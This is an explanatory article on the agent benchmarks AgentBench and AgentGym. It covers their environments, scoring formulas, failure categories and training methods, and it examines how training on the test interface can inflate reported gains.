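# Agent benchmarks such as AgentBench and AgentGym: what they measure, and how training on the test interface affects reported gains

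## How an interactive test of a language-model agent works

A language-model agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works through a task in several steps, choosing each action after reading the result of the last. Agent benchmarks test this ability by placing the model in an environment and scoring the outcome. An environment is a program that keeps track of the current situation, carries out the model's commands and returns the results as text. AgentBench has eight environments, including a web shop, a simulated household and a database. AgentGym has fourteen and adds tools for training.

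Developers often train a model on recordings of successful attempts in these same environments, and its score then usually rises. Because the recordings tend to use the same commands and layout as the test, the higher score may reflect better shopping or household planning, practice with those commands, or both.

### One purchase in WebShop

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million Amazon products and 12,087 requests written by crowd workers. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reuses the site and prints one complete attempt, or episode, which is also included in the prompt as a worked example for the models tested.

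The prompt is the text that the model reads before it writes anything. It lists two valid actions, `search[keywords]` and `click[value]`. The value in a click must match something available on the current page. Each reply must contain a thought, then an action. The prompt then gives the request, in this case for a 6.76-ounce bottle of long-lasting L'eau d'Issey perfume at under 100 dollars, and describes the opening page, which has a search bar.

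The agent's first thought is that it should use the search bar, and its action is `search[l'eau d'issey 6.76 fl oz bottle price < 100.00]`. The environment parses this string into the command and the text in the brackets, runs the search and returns a page with ten of the 50 results. The first result is a 6.7-ounce spray for men at $64.98, with the product code B000VOHH8I. The agent writes `click[B000VOHH8I]` and receives the product's page, with two sizes, a price and some buttons. It then writes `click[6.76 fl oz (pack of 1)]` to choose the size and `click[Buy Now]` to make the purchase, which ends the episode after four actions.

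Many attempts end before a normal finish. An agent may reply in the wrong form, name an action that the page does not allow, or run out of turns. In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues record each of these endings separately from a normal finish. The turn limit varies by environment. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) allows ten rounds for a WebShop task and thirty for a household task. Environments also differ in how strictly they treat a faulty reply. Under AgentBench's WebShop prompt, an invalid action does nothing, while its household environment replaces an invalid reply with the most similar valid action.

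The reward is the number that the environment assigns to the result. In WebShop it lies between 0 and 1 and depends on what the agent bought:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

An attribute is a short label, such as "long lasting", that the designers attached to a product and hid from the agent. If the perfume request counts as one attribute, one option (the size) and a price limit, an agent earns 3/3 for buying a suitable bottle in the right size and 2/3 if it forgets to select the size. The type match lowers the reward for a product of the wrong kind that fits the description. In an example from Yao and colleagues, butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free" and come in packs of two.

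WebShop's task score is the average reward times 100, and its success rate is the share of requests that earn a reward of exactly 1. The two can differ widely. Expert human shoppers have a score of 82.1 but a success rate of only 59.6%.

### Thoughts and actions: the ReAct format

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the alternation of thoughts and actions that both AgentBench and AgentGym use. It treats a thought as a kind of action that can be any text, does not change the environment and returns no observation. A thought changes only the context, the running text on which the model bases its next step. The agent's sentence about the search bar has no effect on the shop, but it is part of the model's input when the model writes the query.

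In the ReAct tests on WebShop, Google's PaLM model had one worked example in its prompt and no training on the task. It succeeded on 30.1% of requests when it wrote only actions and on 40.0% when it also wrote thoughts.

Researchers dispute why the format helps. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success in ALFWorld, the household text game that AgentBench also uses, to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand. It also reports that small changes to those examples, such as substituting synonyms, affect performance. The ReAct experiments are partly consistent with this. Yao and colleagues tested the same model in ALFWorld with six prompts that differed only in which two examples they contained and in what order, and its success rate ranged from 48% to 71%. These results involved no training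 on the game, so a prompt's wording can affect performance even without such training.

### The formal description

The WebShop, AgentBench and AgentGym papers all describe an agent task as a partially observable Markov decision process. In this standard six-part mathematical model of step-by-step choice, the next situation depends on the current one and the action taken.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the perfume episode |
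|---|---|---|
| U | possible instructions | the request for the perfume |
| S | possible states of the environment | the current page and the options selected so far |
| A | possible actions | a search with any text, or a click on something the page offers |
| T | the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state | a click on B000VOHH8I leads to that product's page |
| O | possible observations | the text of the page that the shop returns |
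| R | the rule that assigns the reward | the calculation that follows `click[Buy Now]` |

WebShop's transitions are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. "Partially observable" means that the agent reads observations and never the state itself. For example, the product attributes stay hidden. In the perfume episode, the text of the page also stays exactly the same after the agent selects the 6.76-ounce size. The state includes that selection, but the agent can tell only from its own earlier action.

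A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. Xi and colleagues write it as τ = (h₁, a₁, o₁, h₂, a₂, o₂, …), where h is a thought, a is an action and o is an observation, and the sequence ends with the last action. The perfume trajectory has four thoughts, four actions and three returned pages between them. The model's policy, π, gives the probability of each next thought or action based on everything so far. The product of these probabilities over all the turns is the probability of the model's thoughts and actions in the whole trajectory.

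### Tasks, dynamics and interface

The formal description combines three parts that a benchmark designer can change separately. The tasks are the requests and the rule for scoring a purchase. The dynamics are what the actions do. For example, a search leads to a results page, and a click on a product leads to its item page. The interface is the set of names, descriptions, call formats and prompt text through which the agent reads the task, takes actions and sees the results.

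Yao and colleagues built WebShop so that the site's transitions are separate from the requests and rewards. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also separates the interface. In its notation, an environment supplies a set of executable actions and a separate specification that gives each action's name, description and call format.

This separation lets Gu and colleagues rename the actions without changing the shop's code. In one version, `search` becomes `find` and `click` becomes `press`. A small program between the agent and the shop puts the new names into the prompt and the returned pages. When the agent writes `press[B000VOHH8I]`, the program sends `click[B000VOHH8I]` to the shop. The shop returns the same item page with the same price, and the same purchase earns the same reward. In the table's terms, U, S, T and R are unchanged, and only the names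 of the actions in A, and any mention of those names in the text, differ. Any series of choices that completes a task under one set of names completes it under the other in the same number of turns.

The names had in fact varied before anyone changed them on purpose. The WebShop paper writes `choose[...]` for the action that AgentBench calls `click[...]`.

A language model may perform better on one version than the other even if the two are formally equivalent, because it learned associations with the words in earlier training. An experiment that renames actions therefore needs a comparison with models that never trained on the original names.

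### Two ways to train an agent

Trajectory fine-tuning, which papers often call trajectory-SFT (supervised fine-tuning), trains the base model (the model before agent training) to imitate recorded successful trajectories, usually from a stronger model. The objective in Xi and colleagues is the average of log π(τ) over the recordings, which splits into a sum with one term for each thought and one for each action. Training thus raises the probability of the exact recorded text, including both the product code the expert chose and the word `click`. If the model wrote `press` instead, it would mean the same purchase but still count as an error, because the objective compares text, not effects. The first WebShop agents, which learned from 1,012 human trajectories, were less exposed to this problem. They generated search queries as text but chose each click by scoring the buttons on the page, so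 they didn't have to write the click command.

Reinforcement fine-tuning adjusts the model according to the reward its own attempts earn. The objective is the expected reward, so an unusual route to the right bottle earns the same reward as the expert's route. The interface still affects training, since every attempt passes through it and a misspelt command wastes a turn. A higher average reward does not always mean more completed tasks. When Yao and colleagues trained their imitation-trained WebShop agent further with reinforcement learning, its score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 but its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. Its average episode shrank from 9.4 steps to fewer than five, and it matched the requested options less often, though it did better on attributes, product type and price.

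### New tasks, new interfaces and new environments

Developers normally test a trained agent on tasks it has not seen, to guard against memorised answers. Yao and colleagues split the WebShop requests at random into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for development and 500 for testing. A test request for a nightstand may be new to the agent, but the shop, its pages and its two commands are the ones from training. This is matched evaluation, in which an agent is tested on new tasks through the same interface it was trained on.

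An interface rewrite changes the commands, such as replacing `click` with `press`, but keeps the requests and the shop the same. A new environment changes what the agent can act on or what its actions do, as when an agent trained on shopping has to find and clean a bar of soap in a simulated household. New environments nearly always bring new commands too, so a poor result could come from either the environment or the commands.

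One early experiment came close to changing only the environment. Yao and colleagues ran their WebShop agents on the live Amazon and eBay sites without further training, after converting the real pages into the simplified format that the agents knew. The agent with reinforcement training scored 65.9 on Amazon and 62.3 on eBay, close to its 62.4 in the simulation, although its success rates were lower, at 25% and 21%. A simple rule that searches for the request verbatim and buys the first result scored 45.8 and 31.7. Because the test used only 100 requests, the agent's lead over the rule in success rate on Amazon, 25% against 19%, could be chance. The much larger lead in score suggests that the agents had learned something about shopping that did not depend on one catalogue or search engine. The test does not show whether they could have handled an unfamiliar page format, because the conversion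 kept the format constant.

Most reported gains come from matched evaluation, in which the model is tested through the same interface used in its training recordings. For example, a base model might buy the right product on 30 of 100 new requests, and a trained version on 60. Gu and colleagues point out that two different changes in the model could produce this gain. It may have learned what searching and clicking accomplish, or it may have learned to reproduce strings that came before success in the recordings. The score would be the same in either case, so it can't show which change occurred.

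## AgentBench: eight environments and one combined score

Liu and colleagues built AgentBench in 2023 to test general-purpose language models without training them on the tasks. The models receive a prompt, usually with a worked example. Liu and colleagues adapted three of the eight environments (web shopping, household tasks and web browsing) from published datasets and created the other five.

### What the agent sees and does

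| Environment | What the agent reads | What it may do | Score | Tasks (development / test) | Expected turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | a request and the output of a Linux terminal | run commands, submit an answer or declare the task finished | share of tasks solved | 26 / 144 | 8 |
| Database | a question, the table's name and column headings, and the database's replies | run one SQL query per turn or submit an answer | share of tasks solved | 60 / 300 | 5 |
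| Knowledge graph | a question, the entities in it and the results of queries | call one of seven query tools or name a result as the answer | F1, the overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones | 20 / 150 | 15 |
| Digital card game | the rules, both teams of "fish" cards and the course of the battle | choose a fish, an attack and a target, or guess the identity of an enemy fish | 70% win rate, 30% damage done | 12 / 20 | 30 |
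| Lateral thinking puzzles | a strange short story and replies of "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" | ask yes-or-no questions | share of the solution's key points found | 20 / 50 | 25 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | a description of a room, a goal and a list of permitted actions | choose a permitted action, such as opening a cabinet | share of tasks solved | 20 / 50 | 35 |
| Web shopping (WebShop) | a request and the text of the current page | search or click | average reward | 80 / 200 | 5 |
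| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | a goal, part of a page's code and the previous actions | choose a page element, then click, type or select an option | share of steps that match a human's | 31 / 177 | 10 |

Some of these environments accept any method that produces the right result. Each operating-system task runs in a fresh Docker container, an isolated copy of Linux. In the worked example, the agent has to count the files in the folder `/etc`. It lists them, but the output is too long and gets cut off, so it runs a command that returns only the count, 220. A series of scripts checks the result, and the agent succeeds only if every script passes. For tasks that change a table, the database environment computes a short code from the table's contents and compares it with the code for the correct table, so the agent can use any SQL that produces the correct table.

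The scoring for web browsing is much stricter. It compares each of the agent's steps with the step a human annotator took on the same page, so an agent that takes a different but workable route loses points. Liu and colleagues score single steps because even the best models of the time completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks. A small trained model also narrows each page to ten candidate elements before the agent chooses, so the agent cannot select the right element if it is not among the ten.

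The knowledge graph is Freebase, which contains more than 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. The agent explores it with tools such as `get_relations`, which lists the kinds of facts recorded about an entity, and `get_neighbors`, which finds the entities connected to it by one of those kinds of facts. Liu and colleagues kept only questions that need at least five tool calls. The prompt includes a worked example because models produced almost nothing useful without one.

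In the puzzles, GPT-3.5, which is also one of the tested models, answers the agent's questions as host and judges whether the agent has found each key point. Liu and colleagues compared its judgments with human ones and found it sometimes too lenient on two secondary measures, especially with open models, but they considered the main score as good as one given by a human judge.

### Splits and toolkit

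The development split has 269 tasks and the test split has 1,091. Liu and colleagues estimate that a full run takes about 4,000 model calls on the development split and 13,000 on the test split. In their original paper, they publish the environments, answers and checking scripts of the development split and keep the test split private. In the 2024 conference version, they describe all the datasets as public and cut the web-browsing test from 177 tasks to 100.

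Even a private test split would have given only partial protection against leaks, because some of its tasks came from public collections. The shopping requests come from the first 500 in WebShop's data, and the household tasks come from a published ALFWorld test set. For the database tasks, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate new rows and queries, partly to prevent such leaks.

The toolkit consists of three programs that communicate over HTTP. A task server runs the environments, an agent server runs the model, and an evaluation client assigns tasks and passes messages between them. The programs can run on different machines, and the client can resume an interrupted test. To test a new model, a developer only has to make it available at a web address.

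Every model gets the same prompts and action formats and runs at temperature 0, which means it always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). When an episode grows beyond about 3,500 tokens, the toolkit drops the oldest turns and adds a notice that they were removed. These shared settings make the comparison fairer, but each environment's score still comes from a single interface, which may suit some models better than others.

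### Working out the overall score

Average scores differ widely between environments. The 27 models of the original study averaged 30.7 in web shopping and only 3.5 in the puzzles. In a plain average, web shopping would count for much more than the harder environments. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each of a model's scores by the average for that environment and then take the mean of the eight results:

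overall score = (1/8) × sum over the eight environments of (model's score ÷ average score of the 27 models)

| Environment | Average of 27 models | GPT-4's score | GPT-4 ÷ average | Effect of 10 more points on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.93 | 0.12 |
| Database | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.46 | 0.10 |
| Knowledge graph | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.23 | 0.09 |
| Card game | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.21 | 0.10 |
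| Puzzles | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.74 | 0.36 |
| Household | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| Web shopping | 30.7 | 61.1 | 1.99 | 0.04 |
| Web browsing | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.50 | 0.11 |

GPT-4's published overall score, 4.01, is the average of its eight ratios, which add up to 32.06. A score of 1 corresponds to the average of the 27 models, many of them small and weak. GPT-4 therefore did about four times as well as that average, with each environment counted equally, but the score doesn't measure what share of the tasks it solved.

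Under this weighting, a ten-point gain in the puzzles raises the overall score almost nine times as much as the same gain in web shopping. The difference per task is even larger because there are 50 puzzles and 200 shopping requests. Fully solving one more puzzle raises a model's overall score by 0.071, about 35 times the 0.002 it gains from making a perfect purchase where it previously earned nothing.

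A single environment can decide which of two models ranks higher. Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B share the same base model, but Vicuna learned from conversations between users and OpenAI's models. Its overall score is 0.93, against 0.77 for Llama. Liu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that high-quality training conversations produce better agents. But Vicuna scored 8.0 in the puzzles and Llama scored 0, and without the puzzles Llama leads by 0.88 to 0.74. Llama's lead depends on the card game, where it scored 26.4 and Vicuna 0.1 over only 20 test games. Vicuna did better in five of the eight environments, which gives some support to Liu and colleagues' view, but the overall scores are weak evidence for it.

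Liu and colleagues keep the weights fixed for later models. The conference version adds Claude 3 Opus at 3.11 and GLM-4 at 2.89, both calculated using the average scores of the first 27 models. This keeps old and new scores on the same scale, but the puzzles keep their large weight even if later models solve them easily.

### How episodes end

AgentBench sorts episodes into five categories by how they end. "Completed" means the episode finished normally, whether or not the answer was right. "Context limit" means the text of the episode became too long for the model, which happened only with two older OpenAI models. "Invalid action" means the agent chose an action in the right format that the environment did not allow. "Turn limit" means the agent ran out of turns or kept repeating itself.

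| Environment | Completed | Context limit | Invalid format | Invalid action | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.9% |
| Database | 37.9% | 0.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Card game | 51.2% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% |
| Puzzles | 14.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Household | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 22.1% |
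| Web shopping | 54.9% | 0.0% | 17.2% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Web browsing | 56.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |

The operating-system and database environments have similar average scores, 10.8 and 13.0, but models failed for different reasons. In the operating-system environment, most failures were wrong answers in a valid format. Three quarters of attempts finished normally, but only about one in seven of those was correct. In the database environment, more than half of attempts ended with a format error, because the format check is strict and allows no retries.

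About a third of the completed database attempts were correct. If the attempts with format errors had succeeded at the same rate, the average score would have been about 31 instead of 13, with no improvement in the models' SQL. This estimate probably overstates the loss from format errors, since models that break the format may also write worse SQL. Still, a model could gain a good deal in this environment just by learning the required reply format.

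Even GPT-4 made such errors. In one example from the paper, it had to change one value in a table. It explained how SQL's `UPDATE` command works and gave a template with placeholders, but left out the required "Action" label and never wrote the actual query. Liu and colleagues suspect that models fall back on formats they learned in earlier training when the required one is similar but not identical.

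In the household environment, 64.1% of attempts ended with an invalid action, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that replaces an invalid reply with the most similar permitted action. The rule may also have caused errors. In one printed episode, GPT-3.5 has to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It opens cabinet 1, finds only a cloth, closes the cabinet and writes `examine cabinet 2`. The environment replies that cabinet 1 is closed, possibly because the rule replaced the command with one for cabinet 1. The model opens cabinet 1 again and repeats this cycle several times.

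Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 gradually lost sight of its plan, but the trouble seems to have begun when it used the wrong verb. The agent had never walked to cabinet 2, and the reply about the wrong cabinet suggests that the environment had silently turned the command into `examine cabinet 1`. GPT-4 wrote `go to cabinet 2` in the same situation and eventually found the soap. GPT-3.5's planning was also at fault, because it should have noticed the repetition.

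Reaching the turn limit looks more like a sign of weak planning, and it is how most runs end in the puzzles and the knowledge graph. But the benchmark's designers choose that limit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the advantage of reinforcement-trained agents over their base models can shrink, disappear or reverse as the limit tightens.

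Commercial models completed 61.5% of their attempts and open models 39.1%. Format errors and invalid actions together ended 10.6% of the commercial models' attempts and 24.0% of the open models'. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore comes from how well they followed instructions about output format and allowed actions, and the overall score doesn't separate this from planning or knowledge.

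### The results of 2023

GPT-4 led in six of the eight environments. Claude 2 followed with an overall score of 2.49, ahead of the first Claude (2.44) and GPT-3.5 (2.32). The eight commercial models averaged 2.15, and the 19 open models averaged 0.51. The best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96.

Some individual results are odd if the scores measure general ability. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 in the database environment, 36.7 to 32.0. Claude 2 scored 0 in web browsing, where the older Claude had scored 25.0. A mismatch with the expected format could explain that drop more easily than an inability to read web pages. Llama-2-70B has more than five times as many parameters as Llama-2-13B, but it scored about the same overall and far lower in web shopping (5.6 against 25.3). Liu and colleagues reran the Llama tests, got the same outcome, and suggested that the larger model had too little initial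 training for its size.

Liu and colleagues also compared the Llama 2 models with CodeLlama, a version with extra training on program code. At 13 billion parameters, CodeLlama scored 43.8 in web shopping and zero in the card game, while Llama 2 scored 25.3 and 26.4. Liu and colleagues explain that the worked example in the shopping prompt lays out the whole procedure, so a model can get a satisfactory score by following it mechanically. The card game has no such template and requires the model to respond to an opponent. A high shopping score may therefore show little more than an ability to copy a sequence of steps.

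The small test sets make these scores less certain. GPT-4 completed 39 of 50 tasks in the household environment, so its 78% score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

### The function-calling version and the current leaderboard

On October 10, 2025, Liu and colleagues replaced the main version in the benchmark's code repository with AgentBench FC (function calling). The prompt now includes a tool schema, which lists the available tools and their arguments, and the model answers with a structured call instead of a line of text. The new version covers the household, database, knowledge graph, operating system and web shop environments. It omits the card game, the puzzles and web browsing, though the older versions remain available.

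In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how they converted the five environments. In the household environment, the agent now has a single tool, `take_action`, and must pass commands such as `go to cabinet 2` as its argument. The database environment has one tool for running queries and another for submitting the answer. The overall score is now the plain average of the five success rates. Zhang and colleagues ran each test four times at a temperature of 0.8, which allows some randomness, and averaged the results.

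| Model | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 63.4 | 45.3 | 34.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.4 | 63.2 | 64.1 | 34.5 | 33.7 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.4 | 60.4 | 50.2 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32.1 | 55.8 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 27.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after AgentRL training | 94.5 | 70.4 | 77.0 | 51.7 | 58.6 | 70.4 |

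These scores are not comparable with those from 2023. In web shopping, GPT-3.5's 64.1 is an average reward, while GPT-5's 33.7 is a success rate. The household score is a success rate in both versions, yet GPT-5 scored 65.4 and GPT-4, a much older and weaker model, scored 78.0. The 2023 prompt included a worked example of the same type of task. For household tasks, Zhang and colleagues mention such an example only for Qwen2.5-7B, which otherwise failed to produce valid tool calls. The new call format, the missing example and the higher temperature could all have lowered GPT-5's score, and the published results don't separate their effects.

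Their comparison is also inconsistent within the new version. For AgentLM, an older family of models trained on agent trajectories, the table uses average rewards in web shopping and success rates elsewhere, which raises its overall average. In the knowledge graph environment, commercial models received a worked example and the models that Zhang and colleagues trained did not, which, if anything, favours the commercial models.

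Function calling has not eliminated format errors. Before training, Qwen2.5-14B completed 95.7% of its database attempts but only 7.0% of its household attempts. In one household task, it repeatedly wrote actions such as `look` without using the `take_action` tool, and it kept searching cabinets when the object was on a countertop. After reinforcement fine-tuning in the five environments, it completed 92.6% of household attempts, and its household success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.5%. In that same task, the trained model used the tool correctly and searched the countertops first. The higher score reflects some mixture of better tool use and better searching.

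According to the AgentBench repository, the current household environment uses more and more memory and disk space until someone restarts it. In the older version, the knowledge graph relies on an unstable online service unless the user sets up a local copy.

The *AgentBench* leaderboard on Steel.dev (2026), a site that tracks results for AI agents, listed ten systems for the function-calling version on April 16, 2026. Five models trained with AgentRL held the top five places, with scores from 70.4% down to 60.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came sixth with 58.9%, the best result for a model without that training. The list included no newer commercial model, so it is weak evidence of how the strongest systems of 2026 perform. The site warns that the results may come from different versions of the test software.

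The fifth-place model, Qwen2.5-3B, has only 3 billion parameters, but it was trained in the same five environments, through the same tools, before the test. Its rank above Claude Sonnet 4.5 is good evidence that such training raises an AgentBench score, but not that Qwen2.5-3B is the better agent in general.

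## AgentGym: one platform for demonstrations, training and testing

AgentBench only tests models, while AgentGym also supplies recorded solutions and the software to train on them. Xi and colleagues released AgentGym as a preprint in 2024 and revised it for the ACL conference in 2025. It consists of a platform that runs 14 environments, a pool of about 20,500 instructions, a test set of 1,160 tasks called AgentEval, and two sets of successful trajectories. AgentTraj has 6,130 trajectories, and AgentTraj-L extends it to 14,485.

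### The platform and its environments

Each environment runs as a separate web service, which prevents conflicts between their software packages. All the services accept the same HTTP requests. For example, `/createEnv` starts an environment, `/observation` returns the current text, `/available_actions` lists what the agent may do, `/step` carries out an action and `/reset` restarts the environment. A developer can use these requests to record demonstrations, train a model and test it.

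The interface that Xi and colleagues call unified is the same across environments only for the programmer. The model still has to write `click[...]` in the shop and `craft ... using ...` in the crafting game. For the model, the environments mainly have the ReAct layout in common.

| Environment | What the agent does | Instructions | Test tasks | AgentTraj | AgentTraj-L | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
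| WebShop | buys a product | 6,910 | 200 | 1,000 | 3,930 | 10 |
| WebArena | uses realistic copies of websites | 812 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| ALFWorld | does household tasks | 3,827 | 200 | 500 | 2,420 | 30 |
| SciWorld | does school science experiments | 2,320 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,120 | 30 |
| BabyAI | moves through a grid of rooms | 900 | 90 | 400 | 810 | 20 |
| TextCraft | crafts Minecraft items | 544 | 100 | 300 | 374 | 20 |
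| Maze | finds a way to a goal | 240 | 25 | 100 | 215 | 15 |
| Wordle | guesses a five-letter word | 980 | 25 | 500 | 955 | 8 |
| Weather | answers questions with a weather tool | 331 | 20 | 160 | 311 | 10 |
| Movie | answers questions with a film database | 235 | 20 | 100 | 215 | 12 |
| Academia | answers questions about research papers | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Sheet | edits a spreadsheet | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
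| TODOList | manages a personal agenda | 155 | 20 | 70 | 135 | 15 |
| BIRD | writes a database query | 3,200 | 200 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1 |

These counts are from the ACL version and total 20,494 instructions. The preprint has 15 more weather and movie questions, for a total of 20,509. SciWorld, BabyAI and Sheet are scored by average reward, and the other environments by success rate.

The platform is less varied than its 89 task types suggest, because BabyAI accounts for 40 of them and SciWorld for 30. BIRD, which supplies almost a third of AgentTraj, allows only one turn, so a model can't learn from those demonstrations how to react to an observation.

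Some environments already had enough instructions. For others, including WebShop, Xi and colleagues generated instructions by rule. The weather, movie and to-do tools each started with 20 questions. OpenAI's GPT models wrote variations on these, and people checked the results. Xi and colleagues drew the test questions for these tools from the enlarged pools, so a test question may closely resemble one used in training.

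### From an instruction to a score

A typical WebShop instruction is to buy a black swimsuit in size medium for less than 30 dollars. Xi and colleagues randomly set aside 200 of the 6,910 instructions for AgentEval. For some of the other 6,710, a commercial model such as GPT-4-Turbo or a human annotator attempted the purchase, writing a thought before each action. Xi and colleagues then filtered the attempts by reward and correctness and used those that passed as training data. In AgentTraj, models produced 700 of the WebShop demonstrations and people produced 300.

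Where a correct sequence of actions already exists, as in SciWorld, Maze, Wordle and BIRD, GPT-4-Turbo only adds a thought to each action. These thoughts therefore explain choices that GPT-4-Turbo did not make.

The model trains for three passes over the demonstrations, mixed with ordinary conversations to preserve its general use of language. The trained agent then attempts the 200 reserved requests without a worked example in its prompt, while models that never trained on such demonstrations receive worked examples.

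AgentEval is a matched evaluation for any model trained on AgentTraj. The requests are new, but the environments, action names and reply format are the same as in training. Xi and colleagues also used the same prompt template for human demonstrators, model demonstrators and evaluation, as they explain in the appendix to the ACL version. Other researchers have since trained models on AgentTraj and tested them with renamed actions, or used AgentGym's tasks to study transfer between environments.

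### AgentEvol: learning from the agent's own successes

Demonstrations are expensive, so Xi and colleagues also developed a way for an agent to produce its own training data. The preprint calls it AgentEvol. It works as follows:

1. Train the base model on AgentTraj. The result is the initial agent.
2. Have the current agent attempt each instruction in the training pool once, with some randomness in its choices. This pool is larger than the set of instructions with demonstrations in AgentTraj.
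3. Collect the rewards and treat anything below 1 as 0.
4. Combine the successful attempts with AgentTraj and train on the mixture, starting from the initial agent and not from the latest one.
5. Return to step 2 with the new agent. The main experiments use four rounds.

The preprint derives this procedure from a view of reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. Let π(τ) be the probability that the agent produces trajectory τ, and let q be any other distribution over trajectories. Then:

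log P(success) ≥ E_q[log P(success | τ)] − KL(q ‖ π)

E_q is an average over trajectories drawn from q, and KL measures how far q is from the agent's own distribution. The algorithm raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps. Exploration holds the agent fixed and finds the best q, which is proportional to π(τ) × P(success | τ). In other words, it takes the agent's own attempts and gives more weight to those that succeed. Xi and colleagues assume that the probability of success is proportional to the reward, r. Learning then holds q fixed and moves the agent towards it, by maximising:

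J(θ) = E[r(τ) log π_θ(τ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the average is over the previous agent's attempts and the original demonstrations. Because r is either 0 or 1, failed attempts drop out of the formula, leaving ordinary imitation of successful ones. The ACL version makes this explicit by discarding failures before training and removing r from the learning objective. It also renames the method AgentSTaR. The main scores are identical in both versions, so only the name and presentation changed.

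Like trajectory fine-tuning, this objective still rewards exact text. The agent learns to reproduce the wording of its own successful attempts, which it first learned from the demonstrations, so nothing in the method encourages it to use different action names.

Restarting from the initial agent in each round makes training more stable. When Xi and colleagues continued from the latest agent instead, scores rose at first but often fell in later rounds, probably because of overfitting.

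### Results on AgentEval

The main experiments use Llama-2-Chat-7B, an open model from Meta, in the 11 environments that have demonstrations.

| Environment | Test tasks | Untrained | AgentTraj | AgentTraj-L | AgentEvol | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 0.5 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 15.5 |
| ALFWorld | 200 | 2.0 | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 67.5 |
| SciWorld | 200 | 0.8 | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 | 14.4 |
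| BabyAI | 90 | 0.2 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| TextCraft | 100 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| Maze | 25 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 68.0 |
| Wordle | 25 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 88.0 |
| Weather | 20 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 80.0 |
| Movie | 20 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 95.0 |
| TODOList | 20 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| BIRD | 200 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 16.0 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in the larger environments. In WebShop, AgentEvol scored 76 points higher than the untrained model, and imitating the 1,000 demonstrations in AgentTraj had already produced 66 of those points. The untrained model scored 2% or less in every environment. In the movie and to-do environments, it used every available turn on average, which suggests it could not operate the tools well enough to finish.

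AgentEvol scored higher than imitation of AgentTraj-L in seven environments, lower in three and the same in one. Xi and colleagues treat this as evidence that exploration is better than more demonstrations, but many of the differences are small. The three-point lead in WebShop comes from six purchases out of 200, which could easily be chance. In the tool environments, one task changes the score by five points. The clearest differences are in Movie, where AgentEvol solved 12 tasks and imitation solved one, and in SciWorld, where AgentEvol did far worse.

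The turn limit may explain the Movie result. After imitation, the agent used an average of 10.8 of its 12 turns, so many attempts probably reached the limit. After AgentEvol, it used an average of 3.2. AgentEvol learns only from attempts with a perfect reward, which is a weakness on SciWorld, where an agent that rarely completes a long experiment produces few examples to learn from. AgentTraj-L, by contrast, includes more than 1,000 additional correct solutions.

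Xi and colleagues also tested how much the larger pool of instructions matters. They restricted exploration to the instructions used in the first stage of training:

| Environment | AgentTraj only | AgentEvol, same instructions | AgentEvol, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 66.5 | 70.0 | 77.0 |
| ALFWorld | 77.5 | 80.5 | 88.0 |
| BabyAI | 69.3 | 70.7 | 82.9 |
| TextCraft | 44.0 | 49.0 | 65.0 |

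Most of the further gain disappeared. Having the agent attempt each instruction three times instead of once added little. AgentEvol's advantage over imitation of AgentTraj therefore comes mainly from practice on a wider range of tasks in the same environments.

Two examples in the ACL version suggest that this practice teaches different skills in different environments. In WebShop, the agent must buy black men's trousers in size large for less than $50. Before AgentEvol, it searches correctly but buys a pair of jeans at $63.05. Afterwards, it enters the same search, chooses a pair at $16.79, selects the colour and size, and earns the full reward. The agent uses the commands properly both times, but improves at applying the price limit and selecting the options.

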